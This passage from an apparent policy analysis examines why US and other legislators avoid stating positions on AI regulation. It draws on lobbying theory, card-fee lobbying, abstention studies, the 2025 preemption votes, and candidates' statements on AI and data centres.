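Austen-Smith and Wright tested the idea on the 1987 fight over Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court. Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, then a Democrat, described something similar when he said the organised lobby groups had cancelled each other out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Backers Blame Bork Defeat on Lobbying by Foes*. Civil rights organisations had mobilised Black voters on one side, and conservative white voters had organised on the other.

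Hall and Deardorff (2006) explain the same behaviour differently. They treat lobbying as a subsidy, in which a group gives its allies information, political intelligence and labour so that they can do more of what they already want to do. If Austen-Smith and Wright are right, an industry attack will prompt friendly groups to defend a legislator who is thinking of backing AI safety rules, whereas if Hall and Deardorff are right, help goes to committed allies already working on the issue and a hesitant legislator should expect little.

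Campaign advertising fits the first pattern because a group can see its rival's advertisements and answer them in the same race. Such counter-spending makes a threat less frightening, as it did in a 2026 New York primary where both sides of the AI dispute spent money. But if voters react more strongly to bad news than to good, as Weaver argued, a friendly group has to spend more than a dollar to offset a dollar of attacks.

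### Getting paid to wait

Politicians may also want the contest between donors to continue. Interest groups organise to avoid losses from government as well as to obtain gains, as McChesney observed in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation*. Legislators can therefore raise money by selling favours or by threatening an industry and accepting payment for leaving it alone, which is called rent extraction. As Sidak summarises McChesney's argument in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power*, legislators extract part of the wealth that they refrain from taking. Virginia Institute's *Money for Nothing* compares the practice to a trick in William Faulkner's *The Reivers*, in which farmers plough and soak the road at night and then charge drivers to pull their cars out of the mud.

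Anyone who makes money this way should avoid a final decision, because the industry has nothing left to pay for once a bill passes or is certain to fail. The incentive to wait is stronger if a second interest wants the bill, because both will pay while it is pending. *Extortion*, a review in The Objective Standard of a popular book by Peter Schweizer, reports that he calls such a bill a "double-milker" and uses the online piracy bills of 2011 as his example. Hollywood supported them, Silicon Valley opposed them, and together they spent more than $100 million on lobbying. That figure is limited evidence that members of Congress profited, since lobbying money goes to lobbyists.

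A reviewer published by the Independent Institute raises a better objection by asking why Charles Schumer would threaten tighter gun control if the threat mainly brought contributions to members who opposed it. The person who makes the threat has to be able to collect the money. An ordinary member who keeps quiet on AI does little to prolong the dispute, and the resulting donations go to hundreds of other people. Rent extraction is more plausible for party and committee leaders, who control the agenda and raise money for their colleagues.

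### Banks against retailers

The US dispute over card fees is a good test, because both sides were rich and Congress eventually voted. When a customer pays by card, the shop pays a fee, most of which goes to the bank that issued the card. Banks were collecting about $48 billion a year from these fees in 2011 (Carter and Grim, *Swiped*, 2011). Retailers wanted Congress to limit the fees.

Until 2010 Congress did what the rent-extraction theory predicts. Retailers had lobbied for years over card fees without getting a vote in either chamber (MPR News, *Duel over debit card fees leaves consumers in the middle*, 2010). In May 2010, 64 senators, 17 of them Republicans, supported Senator Dick Durbin's amendment to limit debit-card fees, and it became part of that year's financial reform law. The Federal Reserve proposed cutting the average fee from 44 cents to 12, and the banks backed a bill by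 Senator Jon Tester to delay the cut.

Both sides then lobbied Congress heavily. Carter and Grim counted 118 former officials and aides registered to lobby for the banks and at least 124 for the retailers. In Arkansas, where Walmart has its headquarters, both senators and a House member said they were undecided. One of the senators, Mark Pryor, explained that the state had many banks and credit unions too. Representative Renee Ellmers of North Carolina added her name to a bill for delay, then removed her name and said she was undecided. These legislators behaved as the theory of cross-pressure predicts. But Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, who had friends on both sides, stood by his earlier vote for the retailers and admitted that the bankers weren't happy.

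Legislators could safely stay undecided in public because hardly any voters were following the issue. In a poll that the retailers paid for, nearly half the respondents had never heard of it, although 70% supported the cut once someone explained it to them.

Tester had promised a vote on 31 March 2011, the last day of a fundraising quarter, but did not call one. Carter and Grim's explanation is that he did not yet have the votes, which is simpler than rent extraction, though the date fits that theory too. In June his bill fell short of the 60 votes it needed. The retailers had won again, despite an advertising budget that their lobbyist told Roll Call was nowhere near what the banks were spending (*Financial Services Swipe Fee Sweepstakes*, 2011).

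Money did not obviously buy votes either. American Banker's *Surprise* examined 12 senators who had supported the retailers in 2010 and the banks in 2011. The banks' lead over the retailers in gifts to these senators shrank from $221,000 in the 13 months before the first vote to $67,000 in the 13 months after it, whereas it should have grown if contributions had changed their minds. Six of the 12 received more from retailers in the second period and still voted with the banks. The article suggests other reasons, including that the proposed cut was deeper than many had expected and that banks were less unpopular by 2011. Banks had also been fighting many other parts of the reform law in 2010, while retailers cared only about this one. These figures don't measure the effect of threats, because they leave out gifts that banks withheld from opponents.

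The sums also look too small for a profitable extortion scheme. Banks collected about $1.35 billion a month in debit-card fees, and the proposed rule would have cut that by nearly three-quarters, so each month of delay was worth about $1 billion to them. In the first three months of 2011, members of the banks' coalition gave a little over $2 million to members of Congress and the parties. Even if all of that money was given because of card fees, it was less than a tenth of 1% of what the delay was worth.

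Credit-card fees, which the 2010 law left alone, offer McChesney better support. Durbin and Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican from Kansas, have promoted a bill to increase competition in credit cards since 2022, according to Payments Dive. In 2025 they failed to attach it to a law on stablecoins (digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency), and a supporter told Digital Transactions that the payments industry was trying to avoid a vote. In January 2026 Marshall dropped plans to offer it as a committee amendment after intense lobbying by financial institutions (CU Times, *Sen. Marshall Drops Swipe Fee Amendment After Credit Union Pushback*, 2026). An attempt to add it to a housing bill also failed that year, according to CardRates. Three more senators, Angus King, Cynthia Lummis and Bernie Moreno, signed on in August (PYMNTS, *Credit Card Competition Act Gains New Senate Support*,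 2026), and in October President Trump was still urging Congress to pass it.

A long delay like this can also happen without rent extraction. According to a Cato Institute review of the book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, the status quo usually wins because policymakers have little attention to spare and fear losses more than they value gains. The card-fee record cannot rule out that explanation. Durbin and Marshall, the legislators most closely involved, were trying to force a vote, whereas rent extraction would have required them to delay one. If rent extraction did occur, someone else was responsible, and nobody has shown who.

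The case does show that threats can backfire. A lawyer for the retailers' side said Marshall became more determined to fight for the bill after the banks began campaigning against him in Kansas, according to CardRates. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but the story should still worry AI groups, since Tomorrow Together attacked Marshall and other senators over AI in October 2026.

### A worked example

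An invented example shows how threats, counter-spending and voters combine. Suppose a legislator who says nothing about strict AI rules has a 0.55 chance of re-election. If she backs the rules, she gains 0.02 from voters who like them, loses 0.08 to hostile advertisements and gains 0.05 from friendly ones, which leaves her at 0.54. If she opposes them, she loses 0.03 with voters and 0.05 to hostile advertisements and gains 0.06 from friendly ones, which leaves her at 0.53. Silence is her best choice by one percentage point. Each later row of the table changes one thing and keeps the other starting numbers the same.

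| What changes | Back strict rules | Oppose them | Say nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | Say nothing |
| Friendly money fully matches attacks on backers | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 | Back |
| Voters reward backing by 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | Back |
| Voters punish silence by 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | Back |
| Groups can reach only one speaker in four | 0.5625 | 0.5225 | 0.55 | Back |
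| Pro-regulation groups have no money | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.55 | Oppose |
| Neither side has money | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 | Back |

Without any campaign money, this legislator would follow her voters and back the rules. If only the industry spends, she opposes them. If pro-regulation groups also spend, but somewhat less than the industry, she goes quiet. If they spend enough to fully offset the attacks on her, she backs the rules again. Rival money can therefore lead a legislator to stay quiet or to take a position, depending on how much of it there is and what she would have said without it, so knowing only that both sides are spending isn't enough to predict which she will do.

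Silence is the best choice in this example only under certain assumptions. Advertisements probably move fewer votes in most general elections than assumed here, and if their effects were half as large, backing the rules would give her 0.555, more than silence would. The result would also change if the industry group attacked legislators for saying nothing. An attack that took 0.02 from a silent legislator would have the same effect as the voters' penalty in the table.

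She may also care about the policy itself. Let *v* be the chance of re-election she would give up to support rules she believes in. Backing them is then worth 0.54 + *v*, so she speaks if *v* is more than 0.01. That threshold is low, but one member's statement seldom changes a law. If hers had one chance in 1,000 of deciding the outcome, she would have to value the rules at more than ten times her seat. A committee chair with one chance in 20 would have to value them at only a little more than a fifth of a seat. This gives the chair more reason to speak, but it also gives donors more reason to attack.

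For any set of numbers, silence beats backing the rules when

*t*(*h* − *f*) > *g* + *s* + *v*

Here *h* is the damage from hostile advertisements, *f* is the help from friendly ones, *t* is the chance that the groups spend in this legislator's race, *g* is what she gains with voters by backing the rules, and *s* is what she loses with them by staying silent. In the first row, the left side is 0.03 and the right side is 0.02. A similar condition has to hold for opposing the rules, or she will oppose them.

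The left side is large only if the threat is credible, falls on a few people, and isn't countered by friendly donors. A party could also counter it. Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest that the need for protection from such pressure helps explain why parties exist, although the reformers Di Tella watched often faced the attacks without their party's help. The right side is small if the issue has low salience, because voters then neither reward a position nor notice its absence. As AI becomes more salient, the same threats should silence fewer legislators.

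A legislator's best choice also depends on how many others speak. Suppose the groups can afford to attack in 20 races, and friendly donors spend only in those races. If 20 or fewer legislators back the rules, all of them are targets and would do better to keep quiet. If 40 do, each has a 50% chance of being a target, and speaking is the better choice. With these numbers, speaking becomes better than silence once more than 30 have spoken. The same legislators could therefore all be silent or all be outspoken, and in either case none would have a reason to change alone. A joint letter or a scheduled vote can move them from silence to speaking because it lets them take a position at the same time.

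## Voting records: missed votes, abstentions and unrecorded decisions

A scheduled vote puts legislators on record only if they attend and their individual votes are recorded. Those who would rather not take a position can stay away, usually without attracting notice. The average US senator misses 5–10% of roll calls, according to *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025). Most absences have ordinary causes such as illness, travel and campaigning, so researchers looking for avoidance check whether legislators are absent more often when a vote is politically risky for them.

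### Absences in Congress

Cohen and Noll (1991) studied abstentions on eight bills to fund the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a nuclear project that Congress voted on repeatedly in the 1970s and early 1980s. They found that members were more likely to abstain if groups in their constituencies disagreed about the reactor (as described in Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini, 2020, *Abstentions and Social Networks in Congress*).

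Cohen and Noll's theory also distinguishes indifferent members, who stay away when the result is not in doubt, from members under conflicting pressure, who tend to vote with the losing side but abstain when the vote is very close. If this is right, absences from lopsided votes suggest low interest, and absences from close votes suggest conflicting pressure. However, the evidence comes from a single project, and later work on Congress does not support the inference about close votes.

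Battaglini and colleagues studied abstention by members under conflicting pressures that were partly personal. They examined every House roll call on a bill from 2005 to 2015 and treated two members as connected if they had graduated from the same institution at about the same time. A member was under conflicting pressure if a connected colleague had sponsored the bill and most of the member's own party voted against it. Members abstained more often in that situation, but only when the vote was not close and the bill lay outside their main policy interests.

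Moser and Rodríguez (2015), in *Measuring and accounting for strategic abstentions in the US Senate, 1989-2012*, built a statistical model in which a senator's ideology can affect both whether and how he or she votes. It identifies senators who repeatedly abstain for strategic reasons, and bills on which ideology drives the absences. *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* (2016), which draws on this work, describes strategic abstention as relatively rare. In the 2001–2002 Senate it analyses, only 2.58% of votes were missing, and a few senators and motions accounted for many of them. Moser and Rodríguez's model would probably not detect a senator who stayed away because of a donor, since it looks for absences that follow ideology.

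Overall attendance is a poor guide to whether legislators avoid taking positions. According to Brown and Goodliffe, Jones (2003) found that senators with less secure seats missed fewer votes. But most votes are uncontroversial, and a senator in electoral trouble has good reason to attend all of those, so a senator with high overall attendance could still be skipping a few controversial votes to avoid taking a position.

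### State legislatures

Brown and Goodliffe studied far more votes, 2.9 million individual decisions by 4,392 legislators in 64 state chambers in 2011, to test two opposed predictions. Legislators who want to influence policy should be most careful to attend close votes and votes on major bills, while those who want to avoid offending anybody should be most inclined to miss them.

The results for close votes supported the second prediction. Legislators were 46% more likely to miss the closer of two votes when the margins differed by two standard deviations, or about 61 percentage points. Among major bills, absences were around a tenth higher on spending bills and nominations, lower on other fiscal bills, and no different on constitutional amendments.

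A further check supports the finding about close votes. A legislator who is ill or stuck in traffic tends to miss the whole day, whereas one who is dodging a vote can be present for the rest of it. Brown and Goodliffe therefore separated full-day absences from the others. Closeness had no effect on whether legislators missed an entire day. When they excluded those days, the estimated effect of closeness on the remaining absences grew by about 42%.

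The effect is real but small. In Brown and Goodliffe's model, a typical legislator has about a 1.1% chance of missing a vote, so a 46% increase brings it to 1.6%. In a chamber of 50, that is one extra absence for every four close votes. Personal habits matter far more, since a legislator whose tendency to miss votes is two standard deviations above the typical one misses about 16%. Brown and Goodliffe also did not find that legislators with insecure seats were more likely than those with safe seats to avoid close votes, which weakens the view that fear of losing an election explains the absences.

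California counts a missing vote as a no, and the public record shows "no vote recorded" whether a member was sick or avoiding the vote, according to LAist. CalMatters (2024) counted at least 15 bills in 2023 that died for lack of votes without being voted down. In one committee in 2024, a bill to ban non-disclosure agreements in legislative negotiations failed after one Democrat opposed it and five others did not vote. Senator Tom Umberg told CBS News that withholding a vote is sometimes a polite no and sometimes a way to kill a bill without taking a recorded position.

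In the US Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, however many senators attend. A senator who skips that vote on an AI safety bill therefore helps to block it without opposing it on the record.

Thad Kousser, a political scientist and former legislative aide in California, told KPBS (2024) that politicians may skip votes because a missed vote seems harder to use in an attack advertisement than an unpopular no vote. He thinks this is shortsighted. Brown and Goodliffe list several 2012 campaigns that attacked candidates over absences, including one in Utah over 227 missed votes in a year. But those advertisements criticized poor attendance in general, and missing one vote on AI would not by itself give a legislator a poor attendance record.

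### Members who are present and do not vote

The European Parliament offers a cleaner test than any American legislature because its records distinguish members who are absent from members who sign in and then do not vote. Its members also answer both to their national party, which decides whether they can stand again, and to their political group, which hands out posts in the Parliament.

Font (2020), in *Competing principals and non-vote decisions in the European Parliament*, analysed about 208,000 decisions on 395 laws between 2009 and 2014. The chance that a member who was present did not vote was 4% when their national party and political group agreed and 21% when they disagreed. In the most lopsided votes, the figures were 5% and 34%. In the closest votes, the chance was about 3% either way. Font argues that members who do not vote can claim to have missed the vote by accident, without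 displeasing either side, but have to give up that excuse when the result is in doubt.

Formal abstention seems to work much the same way. Mühlböck and Yordanova (2017) found that members of the previous Parliament abstained when torn between their national party, their group and their country's minister. Font's results barely changed when abstentions were counted together with missing votes.

Font's result appears to contradict Brown and Goodliffe's. Close votes made European legislators who were torn between their two organisations more likely to attend, but made American state legislators less likely to. The likely reason is that closeness measures different things in the two studies. Font measured disagreement between a member's two organisations directly, so closeness mainly captured the chance of affecting the result. Brown and Goodliffe had no such measure, and because most votes in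 state legislatures are lopsided, a close vote there is often simply a controversial one.

The best evidence that publicity itself keeps legislators from voting comes from France. Until a reform in February 2014, the National Assembly named only deputies who abstained or broke with their party on ordinary votes. An unnamed deputy might have voted with the party or not voted at all. In one vote on an amendment to the same-sex marriage law, 163 Socialists followed the party line and 114 did not take part, but the public could not tell who was in which group. After the reform, the Assembly published every deputy's choice on ordinary votes too. It had always done so on important votes, which *Legislators in the Crossfire* (Cloléry, 2021) used as a comparison group.

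Publishing the names reduced participation by 8 to 13 percentage points and raised agreement with the party line by 1 to 2 points. Cloléry estimates that these changes were enough to reverse the result of 12% of the votes. This is a working paper on one legislature, but the design is strong. The drop in participation is surprising because deputies had a new reason to attend, since voters could now see who was missing. Cloléry also found that deputies took part less often when their party's position was likely to conflict with their constituents' interests.

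### Why recorded votes are a poor sample

The studies above use votes recorded by name, which are the exception in most legislatures. *Roll-Call Vote Selection* (Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues, 2020) covers the rules of 145 chambers in 105 countries. In 72% of these chambers, the normal voting method for most business leaves no public record of how each member voted, and only 12% use recorded votes for everything. Outside that 12%, members call out, stand or raise their hands unless someone asks for a roll call.

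Ainsley and colleagues could count all votes, recorded or not, in 15 chambers, and on average 12% were recorded. In the five chambers where a single member could demand a roll call, the average was below 1%, so recorded votes can be rare even where they are easy to request.

They also simulated thousands of motions in invented legislatures, where parties asked for a roll call when it would make them look more united than their rivals. The simulation assumed that recording a vote did not change how anybody voted, which is the most favourable assumption for relying on recorded votes. Estimates of legislators' positions and party unity were still wrong. The errors depended on the share of votes recorded, and having a large number of recorded votes did not reduce them.

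Scholars of the US Congress have mostly not worried that recorded votes are a biased sample. Poole and Rosenthal, whose voting scores are the standard measure of ideology in Congress, called the argument "logically correct but empirically irrelevant", as quoted by Ainsley and colleagues. Some evidence from the European Parliament supports that view. In *Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?*, Hix, Noury and Roland (2018) studied a 2009 rule that made recorded votes compulsory for final votes on legislation there, and found no large change in how united the main groups were. Evidence from Switzerland points the other way. Hug (2010) had access to individual members' votes that the lower house did not publish, and found that parties were less united on those votes than on published ones.

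The debate over party unity doesn't help much with AI, because a question that leaders keep off the floor leaves no vote to record, whereas a voice vote at least produces a result. Brown and Goodliffe note that leaders can also use procedural votes to settle a bill's fate early, so that members with difficult seats can safely miss the final vote.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One section barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, and the House did not vote on it separately. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the section and would have voted no because of it. Anyone using that roll call to measure views on AI would have counted her as a supporter of the ban.

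In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban to fit the special rules for budget bills. States that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund. Democrats and some Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, opposed the ban. On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years. It exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, which matter to the music industry in Blackburn's state of Tennessee. But the exemptions covered only laws that did not put an undue burden on AI systems, and critics said this would make them nearly worthless.

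Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying it did not protect the people who most needed protection. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban altogether. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. Cruz voted for it. Only Thom Tillis, who had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, voted to keep the ban.

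The 99 senators who voted to remove the ban did not all oppose it, since Cruz was among them and had spent weeks trying to pass it. But opposition must have been substantial before the vote, because supporters with a secure majority would not have halved the ban's length and added exemptions. Removing the ban took 51 votes if every senator took part. Democrats and the independents who sit with them had 47, so four Republicans were enough. The number of senators who really wanted the ban removed was therefore probably at least 51, and it was at most 98. The roll call cannot narrow that range further.

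Once Blackburn had left, the remaining supporters could expect to lose, so they gave up nothing in policy by voting with the majority. A vote for the ban would have put a senator on record against child-safety laws and against the senator's own state government. Weaver calls joining the majority to avoid blame "jumping on the bandwagon." It is a form of position avoidance, even though it produces a recorded vote, and it spreads any punishment over 99 senators.

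This rush, if there was one, probably happened before the vote rather than during it. Senators vote in alphabetical order, and one well-known paper claims that those early in the alphabet use their place to break with their party. Zelizer's *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?* finds no evidence of this pattern in recent Congresses, the House or three state legislatures. So there is little reason to think that senators late in the alphabet changed their minds as they watched the tally.

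All 100 senators voted, although Font's results suggest that a lopsided vote would have been the easiest for senators in a difficult position to miss. They had little choice, because the Senate was holding an all-night series of votes on a bill that passed hours later by 51 to 50, and neither party could let anyone leave.

### Preemption in the defence bill

Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were considering adding federal preemption of state AI laws to the bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to do so. A member who opposed preemption would then have had to vote against the whole defence bill to record an objection.

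State officials of both parties and some Republicans in Congress protested. In early December Scalise said that the defence bill was not the right place for preemption and that leaders would look for another. The final text did not preempt state AI laws, and Trump instead signed an executive order against them that month.

Preemption had now failed twice in six months, first by a very lopsided vote and then without a vote. Procedure accounts for the difference. Any senator can force votes on amendments to a budget bill, so the leaders could not spare their colleagues the vote that Blackburn and Cantwell sought. They had much more control over the defence bill, whose final text came from negotiations between the two chambers. After the July result, they also had good reason to avoid another vote. A history of preemption based on roll calls would therefore include the July defeat but omit the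 December decision that kept the issue from the floor.

### Votes and the five explanations

Votes are most useful for testing whether leaders are responsible for legislators' silence. In July 2025, when a single senator could force a vote on the proposed ban on state AI regulation, every senator took a position within a day. This fits the agenda-control explanation well. The party-discipline part of that explanation fits less well, because 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted to remove the ban even though officials in Trump's administration had supported it.

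Fear of punishment is harder to detect in roll-call records. The European and French studies show that legislators under conflicting pressure do stay away from votes, but the studies measured pressure from parties and constituents, not threats from donors. The July vote can't be used to test for fear of donors either, because the AI industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, started only the following month. A fair test would compare how often members missed AI votes before and after rival groups began to spend in their districts, but Congress has held too few floor votes on AI to try it.

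Greene's experience is a reason for caution about attributing missed votes and abstentions to ignorance, because her lack of knowledge led her to vote for something she opposed. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the record which legislators know little about AI and which have firm views, at least when AI provisions sit inside long bills.

Researchers could in principle use Cohen and Noll's distinction to separate low salience from cross-pressure, by comparing attendance on close and lopsided AI votes. But Font, like Battaglini and his colleagues, found that cross-pressured members also skip votes that are not close, so either low salience or cross-pressure could explain an absence from a lopsided vote. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know beforehand which members were cross-pressured.

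Sincere disagreements would be visible if Congress voted on each clause separately. One senator might have opposed the ban because it replaced state laws with nothing, but accepted strong federal rules in their place. Another might have opposed any preemption. Both would have voted with Blackburn against the ban. The five-year compromise would have shown some of these differences, but it never came to a vote.

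## Public statements: what officials and candidates say and leave out

Congress has voted so rarely on AI that most evidence of its members' views comes from their speeches, press releases, bills and websites. In a roll call, every member faces the same question on the same day, but outside the chamber members can choose whether to mention a subject at all.

### Who speaks without having to vote

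In *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena*, Highton and Rocca examined which members of the 101st Congress (1989–1991) took positions on abortion outside roll-call votes. Members' decisions depended on how divided their constituents were, how extreme local opinion was, and whether the members shared that opinion. Party differences were less pronounced in these statements than in votes. Highton and Rocca attribute this to party leaders taking less interest in controlling statements, which affect policy less directly than votes do. If this also holds for AI, a member's public silence probably reflects constituents' views more than pressure from party leaders. Abortion is an imperfect guide, though, because most voters already had an opinion about it.

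Grimmer (2013), in *Appropriators not Position Takers*, collected all 64,033 press releases that US Senate offices issued from 2005 to 2007. A statistical model sorted them into 44 topics by vocabulary, and Grimmer and his assistants decided which topics were mainly about national policy and which were mainly about federal money for the senator's state. This let him compare how much of each senator's output went to taking positions and how much went to claiming credit for spending.

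Senators from states that favoured their own party used press releases more to take positions, and less to discuss federal spending, than senators from less friendly states did. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from heavily Democratic Rhode Island, devoted 54% of his press releases to positions and 7% to spending. Mike DeWine, a Republican from Ohio, then a swing state, devoted 64 percentage points more of his to spending than to positions. On average, the share of press releases that took positions was only about three percentage points higher where a senator's party did ten points better in the presidential vote.

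Grimmer also found that senators talked less about a subject when their constituents disagreed with them. In states where public support for tighter immigration rules was ten percentage points higher, the share of output devoted to immigration was 2.4 points lower among the most liberal senators and 3.5 points higher among conservative senators. This is close to direct evidence that senators avoid stating their positions, since they had already voted on immigration and so had views to conceal.

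Grimmer's figures do not suggest that senators go quiet as an election approaches. Senators who faced an election within two years devoted the same share of their press releases to taking positions as other senators did. They issued more press releases overall, including about a fifth more that took positions.

Grimmer picked out 18 weeks when the Iraq war was especially prominent. Democrats from the most Democratic states, such as Ted Kennedy and Joe Biden, took a position in more than half of those weeks. Blanche Lincoln and Mark Pryor of Arkansas did so about half as often. The most ideologically extreme senators were almost twice as likely as moderates to comment on the war. Many moderates therefore stayed silent even on a very prominent issue, and the public debate sounded more polarised than the Senate was.

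On this evidence, members with safe seats should do most of the talking about frontier AI. Zephaniah Roe's *What Washington says about AGI* (January 2026) allows a rough check. Roe had AI models search for public statements by every member of Congress and score them. About 20 members appeared to take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most intellectual work. Seven of them were senators, and only Elissa Slotkin of Michigan came from one of the seven swing states of the 2024 presidential election. Those states elect 14 of the 100 senators, so chance alone would produce about one in seven, and the result doesn't support Grimmer's pattern.

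### How many members have said anything

Roe's search found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Anusha Mathur used a higher standard in NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, looking for enough statements or bills to class each member as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. She could classify 256 members, slightly less than half.

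More lawmakers spoke publicly about AI risk after the alarm of September 2026. That month, LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that lawmakers of both parties were floating proposals amid concern that developers could lose control of frontier models. In November, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members of the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously, in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*

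The counts of 20 and 162 members don't show growth of that size, because they used different criteria. Roe counted members who expected very powerful AI, including several who worried only about losing a race to China, while Amram counted those who took the danger seriously. Amram also had an AI model grade the statements, then checked the grades himself for nearly all the senators but far fewer House members.

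A member can also take the danger seriously without taking a position on the law. When Axios asked about a halt in August, Senator Chris Van Hollen's office did not address it. By November Amram was giving him the top grade, partly for writing that frontier models "pose risks for all of humanity today." Voters can tell from that statement that Van Hollen is worried, but not whether he would require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

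### What candidates put on their websites

Campaign websites are useful for this kind of study because nearly every candidate for Congress has one, while many cannot afford television advertising. Candidates also write them without being prompted by a reporter's question. Most candidates say nothing about most issues, so a website that leaves out AI is not suspicious in itself. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, gave the red score in its *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) only to candidates whose websites did not mention AI.

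The Washington Post repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in August 2026. According to Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism*, the Post found that candidates listed AI and data centres as issues in 40% of races. If every race had two candidates, between 20% and 40% of candidates listed them. AI and data centres appeared more often than cryptocurrency, manufacturing or Israel, and slightly less often than guns.

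Gizmodo also gives the Post's breakdown by party:

| Subtopic | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Broad AI harms | 90% | 10% |
| Data centres | 84% | 16% |
| Police and military use | 77% | 23% |
| Children's safety | 76% | 24% |
| Jobs | 72% | 28% |
| Broad AI benefits | 70% | 30% |
| China and national security | 24% | 76% |

Gizmodo describes these figures as how often each party's candidates talked about a subtopic, but they are almost certainly the two parties' shares of the candidates who raised it, because each pair adds up to 100%. If so, Democrats were 70% of the candidates who mentioned AI's benefits, which does not mean that most Democrats praised AI. Democrats wrote about AI more than Republicans did, so they account for most mentions of nearly every subtopic, with China the exception.

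None of these subtopics covers rules for frontier developers, such as required testing or government approval. Some candidates may have discussed such rules under "broad AI harms", but Post reporter Clara Ence Morse told Desjardins and Anderson in *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* that data centres made up by far the largest share of the AI policies on candidates' websites.

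Candidates' advertising also emphasised data centres. By late September, more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about them, according to a count by the consultancy Absecon Group reported in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres by early September, and the two parties were making largely the same argument, according to an NPR analysis (MPR News, 2026). Tech Oversight counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements on holding technology companies to account (*The AI Election*, 2026). Most commonly, these advertisements linked the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption, though some warned of AI's dangers. Tech Oversight has an interest in a high count because it campaigns against the big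 technology companies.

Grimmer's work helps to explain why even candidates in close races spoke up. The moderates he studied avoided subjects that set their supporters against the rest of the electorate, and data centres did not divide voters this way. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups on the same side. Many candidates in close races also had data centres being built in their districts. *Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) reports that in June more than 200 were under construction in dozens of competitive House districts, and that neither party knew how to handle the reaction.

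### Two questions to the same politicians

Websites and advertisements don't show whether candidates would have discussed frontier AI if someone had asked. In a survey for Axios in August 2026, Otterbein and Thompson asked Democratic presidential hopefuls about a moratorium on data centres, Sanders's call for a halt, and whether they worried that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race with other countries.

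Offices that commented on data centres often did not comment on the halt. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff said she was leading the moratorium bill in the House, but declined to comment on the halt. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Asked about Sanders's plan, he said AI should develop according to the principles of Pope Leo's first encyclical. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Kelly said that communities that don't want data centres should not have them. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising Sanders when he asked what would follow a pause.

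Ocasio-Cortez's reply is the most informative. She has a safe seat, she had taken one of the most aggressive positions on data centres, and her office took the call, so general timidity and lack of interest in AI are poor explanations for her silence on the halt. Her reason may still have been unrelated to industry money, such as not wanting to disagree in public with Sanders, an ally. Her answer also doesn't show that she would have been as reluctant to discuss milder rules.

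About half the hopefuls Axios contacted did not reply, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because politicians ignore most requests of this kind. Mathur emailed every member of Congress to ask whether they agreed with how she had classified them. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, a response rate of about 9%. Members who agreed with her had little reason to reply, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but Axios's rate of about half is not obviously low.

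Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, suggested to Axios that the hopefuls were waiting for the midterm results. Later coverage is consistent with that. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) described Democrats jockeying for position three weeks after the election, and on 1 December Stokel-Walker found clear dividing lines between the front-runners. But September's warnings came between the survey and the election, and may have done as much as the results to prompt the hopefuls to speak.

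### Politicians who changed sides on data centres

Many of the politicians who attacked data centres in 2026 had recently welcomed them. In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, was promoting his state as a centre for Google's AI data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, made data centres a main theme of her campaign, and in August 2026 Abbott halted new ones. He said the companies had failed to work with the state or with local governments and had dug their own graves. Hinojosa called the halt an election-time ploy.

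Abbott's new position was also unclear. Desjardins and Anderson call his measure a pause on construction, while Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) calls it an "audit" of data-centre development while the state studies the effects. Voters who wanted construction stopped and companies that expected it to resume could both find something to like in his position.

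Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had generally supported data centres until his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, criticised him for being too friendly to technology firms. According to Brookings, he then signed an executive order that placed new rules on data centres. Shapiro told voters that he knew they didn't want "irresponsible, burdensome, reckless" data centres in their communities. Few people would disagree with that statement, and he could still approve any project that he considered responsible. Garrity went further and supported a pause.

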